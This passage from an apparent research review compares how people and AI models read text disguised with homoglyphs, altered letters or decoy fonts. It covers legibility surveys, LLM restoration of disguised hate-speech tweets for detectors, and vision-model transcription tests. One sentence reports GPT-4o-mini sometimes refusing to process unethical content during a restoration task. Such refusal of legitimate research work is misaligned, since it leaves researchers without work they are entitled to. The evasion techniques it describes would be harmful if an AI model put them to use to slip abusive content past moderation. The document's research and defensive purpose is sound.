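|---|---|---|---|
| This band sucks anyways | Toxic | 80.4% | Yes |
| Your mother is illiterate! | Toxic | 93.3% | Yes |
| Your house is ugly, too. | Toxic | 93.8% | No |
| I didn't vandalize your user page, idiot. | Toxic | 94.8% | No |
| A reply with a vulgar insult | Toxic | 96.4% | No |
| You are a coward and a fool. | Toxic | 97.9% | Yes |
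| Six harmless sentences | Not toxic | 98.5% to 99.5% | Three of six |

The scores for the harmless sentences provide almost no evidence of whether people could read them, because the correct response was to leave the box empty, and someone who couldn't read the sentence would also have done that.

The lowest score probably has little to do with reading either. The sentence about the band had few marks, and many of the 38 people who didn't tick it may have read it easily but thought it was only mildly rude. Respondents could sometimes classify the other toxic sentences from just one word. For example, anyone who made out either "coward" or "fool" in one of them could classify it correctly.

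Retyping is a better test. Most wrong answers replaced a marked word with a similar one, such as "tube" for "tub" in "The tub leaked water". As with "brunch" and "branch", both words make sense, so people could not use the rest of the sentence to correct the mistake.

Others typed "John laid" for "John lay" in "John lay the ball in the box". Most people would use "laid" here, since "lay" is not standard English in this sentence. Some respondents may have read "lay" correctly and fixed the grammar, while others may have seen the word they expected. The marks did not cause this mistake if it is just as common without them.

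Boucher and colleagues don't mention a group that read the sentences without marks, so it's unclear which errors in their survey the marks caused. In the VIPER experiment, people copied only 72.5% of clean sentences exactly, though the sentences were longer and the scoring was stricter. Something other than the marks could therefore have caused some of the 2% to 7% of wrong answers in the survey.

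The task was probably easier because the researchers hand-picked short sentences with common words and no unusual names or numbers. They also instructed respondents to ignore the marks and gave an example.

The survey is more convincing because people answered quickly. They took just under three minutes on average for all 17 sentences, including reading the instructions and typing. That is about ten seconds per sentence, so they can't have puzzled over each one for long.

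Boucher and colleagues conclude that the marks do not significantly affect comprehension, but the survey supports only the claim that most people can quickly copy short, everyday English sentences with such marks. This result agrees with the earlier results on accents, which leave the original letter in place. The survey provides no evidence about letters with a different shape, such as Fraktur.

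### What a stronger test would include

Researchers have already used most parts of a good test, but not all in one study.

| Study | What readers did | Unaltered text for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Eger and colleagues | Typed out whole sentences | Yes |
| Seth and colleagues | Picked the easier of two altered words | No |
| Le and colleagues | Picked the better of two altered versions | Shown beside them |
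| Boucher and colleagues | Retyped sentences and marked toxic ones | None described |
| *When Watermarks Turn Adversarial* | Said whether they could read a page | Yes |

*When Watermarks Turn Adversarial* (2026) studied document images with watermarks designed to mislead software. Fifteen volunteers gave 3,000 ratings, split equally among clean pages and three kinds of watermarked page. For one kind of attack, they said they could clearly read all the original text in 734 of 750 cases (97.9%). The study distinguishes these self-reports from exact transcription. Self-reports don't catch misreadings such as "ban" for "man".

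A stronger test would therefore use readers who have not seen the original and have them type what they read. A computer could record the time from when the text appears to the first keystroke, which would separate reading from most of the typing.

Besides ordinary sentences, the material should include pseudowords and unfamiliar names, which readers can't guess from their vocabulary. It should be a random sample, so researchers can't favour sentences they find easy. Second-language readers should take the same test as native speakers.

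Finally, the test needs two baselines. Unaltered text shows how many mistakes people make anyway, such as typing "laid" for "lay". Text with the altered letters blanked out shows how much people can guess without seeing those letters.

| Version | Example |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | The bank wrote to Mr Tavor |
| Altered | The b𝔞nk wrote to Mr T𝔞v𝔬r |
| Blanked out | The b_nk wrote to Mr T_v_r |

Each reader should see only one version of a sentence, because anyone who has read the clean version will remember it. If different groups see different versions, the researchers can still compare all three versions of every sentence.

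Most readers will fill in "bank" from the blanked version, but nobody can confidently guess "Tavor", so a reader who types "Tavor" correctly in the altered version must have recognised the letters.

### Separating recognition from guessing

Suppose that readers recover 90% of the altered words in such a test, and that other readers recover 60% of the same words from the blanks. Write A for the first share and B for the second. The share of otherwise unguessable words that readers recovered thanks to the altered letters is

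(A − B) / (1 − B) = (0.90 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.75.

Readers got 90 of 100 words right, but they would have guessed 60 of them from context without seeing the altered letters. Of the other 40 words, they read 30 correctly, or 75%. The text is still quite legible, but 75% is a better estimate than 90% of how often people will correctly read a surname or another word that context can't supply.

The difference grows if a message depends on several such words. With five words, a reader who has a 90% chance of reading each one correctly, independently of the others, gets all five right 59% of the time (0.9⁵). At 75% per word, this falls to 24% (0.75⁵).

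The same score of 90% can mean very different things, depending on the baseline.

| Recovered with the altered letters | Recovered from blanks | Unguessable words recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 88% |
| 90% | 60% | 75% |
| 90% | 85% | 33% |

In the last row, readers recognise only a third of the words they couldn't have guessed. Reporting only the 90% figure would make this text look as legible as the text in the first row.

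The calculation assumes that anyone who can guess a word from the blanks would also get it right when the altered letters are visible, which isn't always true. Readers may restore "_est wishes" as "Best wishes", but a letter that looks clearly like a T could lead some of them to type "Test". If misleading letters are common enough, A can be lower than B, which means readers would have done better with blanks.

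The estimate also needs a lot of data. The margin of error on the 75% would be about 16 percentage points either way with 100 independent words in each condition, and about 5 with 1,000.

None of the reader tests in this section included a version of the text with the altered letters blanked out, so researchers can't tell whether people read those letters or worked out the words from the rest of the text.

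### Machines can use the context too

If readers recover a word mostly from its context, a language model may be able to do the same. Cooper and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They put homoglyphs into tens of thousands of tweets, copying the patterns of real users. They then had the model restore the tweets, either with every non-Latin character replaced by a blank or with the homoglyphs left in place.

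| Version compared with the original | Artificially disguised tweets | Real disguised tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Not restored | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Restored from blanks | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Restored with the characters visible | 0.96 | 0.89 |

For the artificially disguised tweets, most of the improvement came from context alone, which raised average cosine similarity by 0.27. Giving the model the substitute characters added another 0.05. For the real tweets, context added 0.22 and the characters added 0.14. Cooper and colleagues note that 172 of the disguised spellings they collected consisted entirely of homoglyphs. Blanking these out removes the whole word, so the model has to predict it from the rest of the tweet.

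They then checked whether restoration helped four hate speech detectors. The table gives F1 scores on the 700 real tweets for detectors that had no extra training on this material.

| Version of the tweets | Detector 1 | Detector 2 | Detector 3 | Detector 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Restored from blanks | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Restored with the characters visible | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
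| Restored by people | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

After the model restored the tweets with the characters visible, every detector did almost as well on them as on the versions people had written out. A disguise that works against a detector may therefore fail if a language model cleans up the text first.

Smaller models can also do this with suitable training. Lee and colleagues used part of the BitAbuse collection to train a model that processes text character by character. It got 99.8% of the words right in other scam sentences that real scammers had altered, and 97.0% when trained on only 1% of the sentences. These figures include unaltered words, and the scammers often repeated much the same tricks. On a mixture of real sentences and sentences altered by VIPER, accuracy was 95.7% after full training and 56.3% after training on 1%.

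GPT-4o-mini did much worse in the same study, scoring 71.7% on the real scam sentences. This is partly because the scoring compares words by position, so one missing word can make all the later ones count as wrong. The model also sometimes refused to process unethical content.

### How much a model guesses when it reads an image

Vision-language models, which process images as well as text, also rely on context. In *FOCUSVTC*, Zhong, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.5-9B transcribe print whose letters were at most about five pixels high. The model got 1.79% of the characters wrong in news reports and 64.70% in random text of the same size and font.

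The random text contained extra digits and capital letters, which may explain a small part of the gap, but most of the gap must come from the model's knowledge of English. If the test had used only news reports, the model would have appeared able to distinguish the letters clearly by sight. Zhong and colleagues conclude that predictable language can mask visual ambiguity. Tests with human readers can miss this ambiguity too when they use only ordinary sentences.

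Relying on context can cause errors when the text is improbable. In *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) scrambled characters in Ancient Greek and Arabic texts and measured how accurately software copied the result. Error rates rose by 10.55 to 42.45 percentage points for five vision-language models, but by only 2.53 to 6.05 points for two traditional character-recognition programs, which depend much less on knowledge of the language. Changing the order of intact words had little effect on either kind of software. The researchers caution that the models may have "repaired" the strange words or may have had trouble with unfamiliar sequences of letters.

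Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, counted how often models repair scrambled words. When they scrambled the inner letters of English words, as in "sdanartd" for "standard", olmOCR-2-7B wrote the normal word 58.63% of the time, Qwen3.5-4B did so 27.35% of the time, and Gemini-3-Flash never did. Replacing letters with similar ones, as in "stsndord", raised the models' word error rates by 0.23 to 6.77 percentage points compared with unaltered pages.

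Correcting an altered spelling counts as a mistake in these scores, because the task was to copy the page exactly. For a program that looks for insults, writing "standard" for "stsndord" would be a success. A model that copies the altered spelling exactly may also interpret it correctly. A high transcription error rate therefore doesn't by itself show that the disguise worked, so a study has to test a model on the task that the attack is meant to disrupt.

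Models sometimes handle altered text better than people do. In the homework study, the researchers altered nearly every character of one problem and found the result difficult to read. Popular chatbots still answered it correctly, probably because the original is a standard textbook problem. Such an attack is counterproductive, since it hinders the student without affecting the chatbot.

### Text that people read and models do not

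Some images are still easy for people to read but hard for models. In a 2025 study that also cut up Chinese idioms, Zhang and colleagues split 100 eight-letter English words in half and overlaid the halves, one in red and the other in green. For "hardware", "hard" and "ware" shared the same space. Ten readers reportedly identified all the words, while the best model, GPT-5, got about 20% right. Knowing English can't explain the difference, because the models know these words too, and the difficulty seems to lie in separating the shapes.

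A more recent study, *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026), used a typeface called Decoy Font, which draws the thin outline of one letter over the soft shading of another. In one image, the outlines spell "SORRY ROBOT" and the shading spells "HAPPY HUMAN". The researchers made 300 such images and asked ten people to type everything they could read without guessing. They also tested six models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.

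| Text and image size | People | Six models |
|---|---|---|
| Outlined text, full size | 99.7% | 80.3% to 99.7% |
| Shaded text, full size | 96.3% | 0% to 1.0% |
| Shaded text, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels | 98.7% | 93.7% to 100% |

An answer counted as correct only if the whole text was right. The models failed on the shaded text at full size even when they were told it was there and how to look for it. Some got a few letters right and filled in the rest with plausible ones, but most produced a phrase unrelated to the hidden text.

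The result for human readers is strong, but the participants saw images in both sizes, and a small image shows the shaded text without the outlines. Anyone who saw the small version first would have known what to look for in the large one.

Neither experiment used Unicode substitutes, so the results don't show that Fraktur or Cyrillic letters would have the same effect. Stronger models have come out since the Decoy Font test, and apparently no one has published results for them on these images. The last row of the table suggests that shrinking the image is an easy countermeasure. Shrinking removes the outlines, and the same six models can then read the hidden text about as well as people do.
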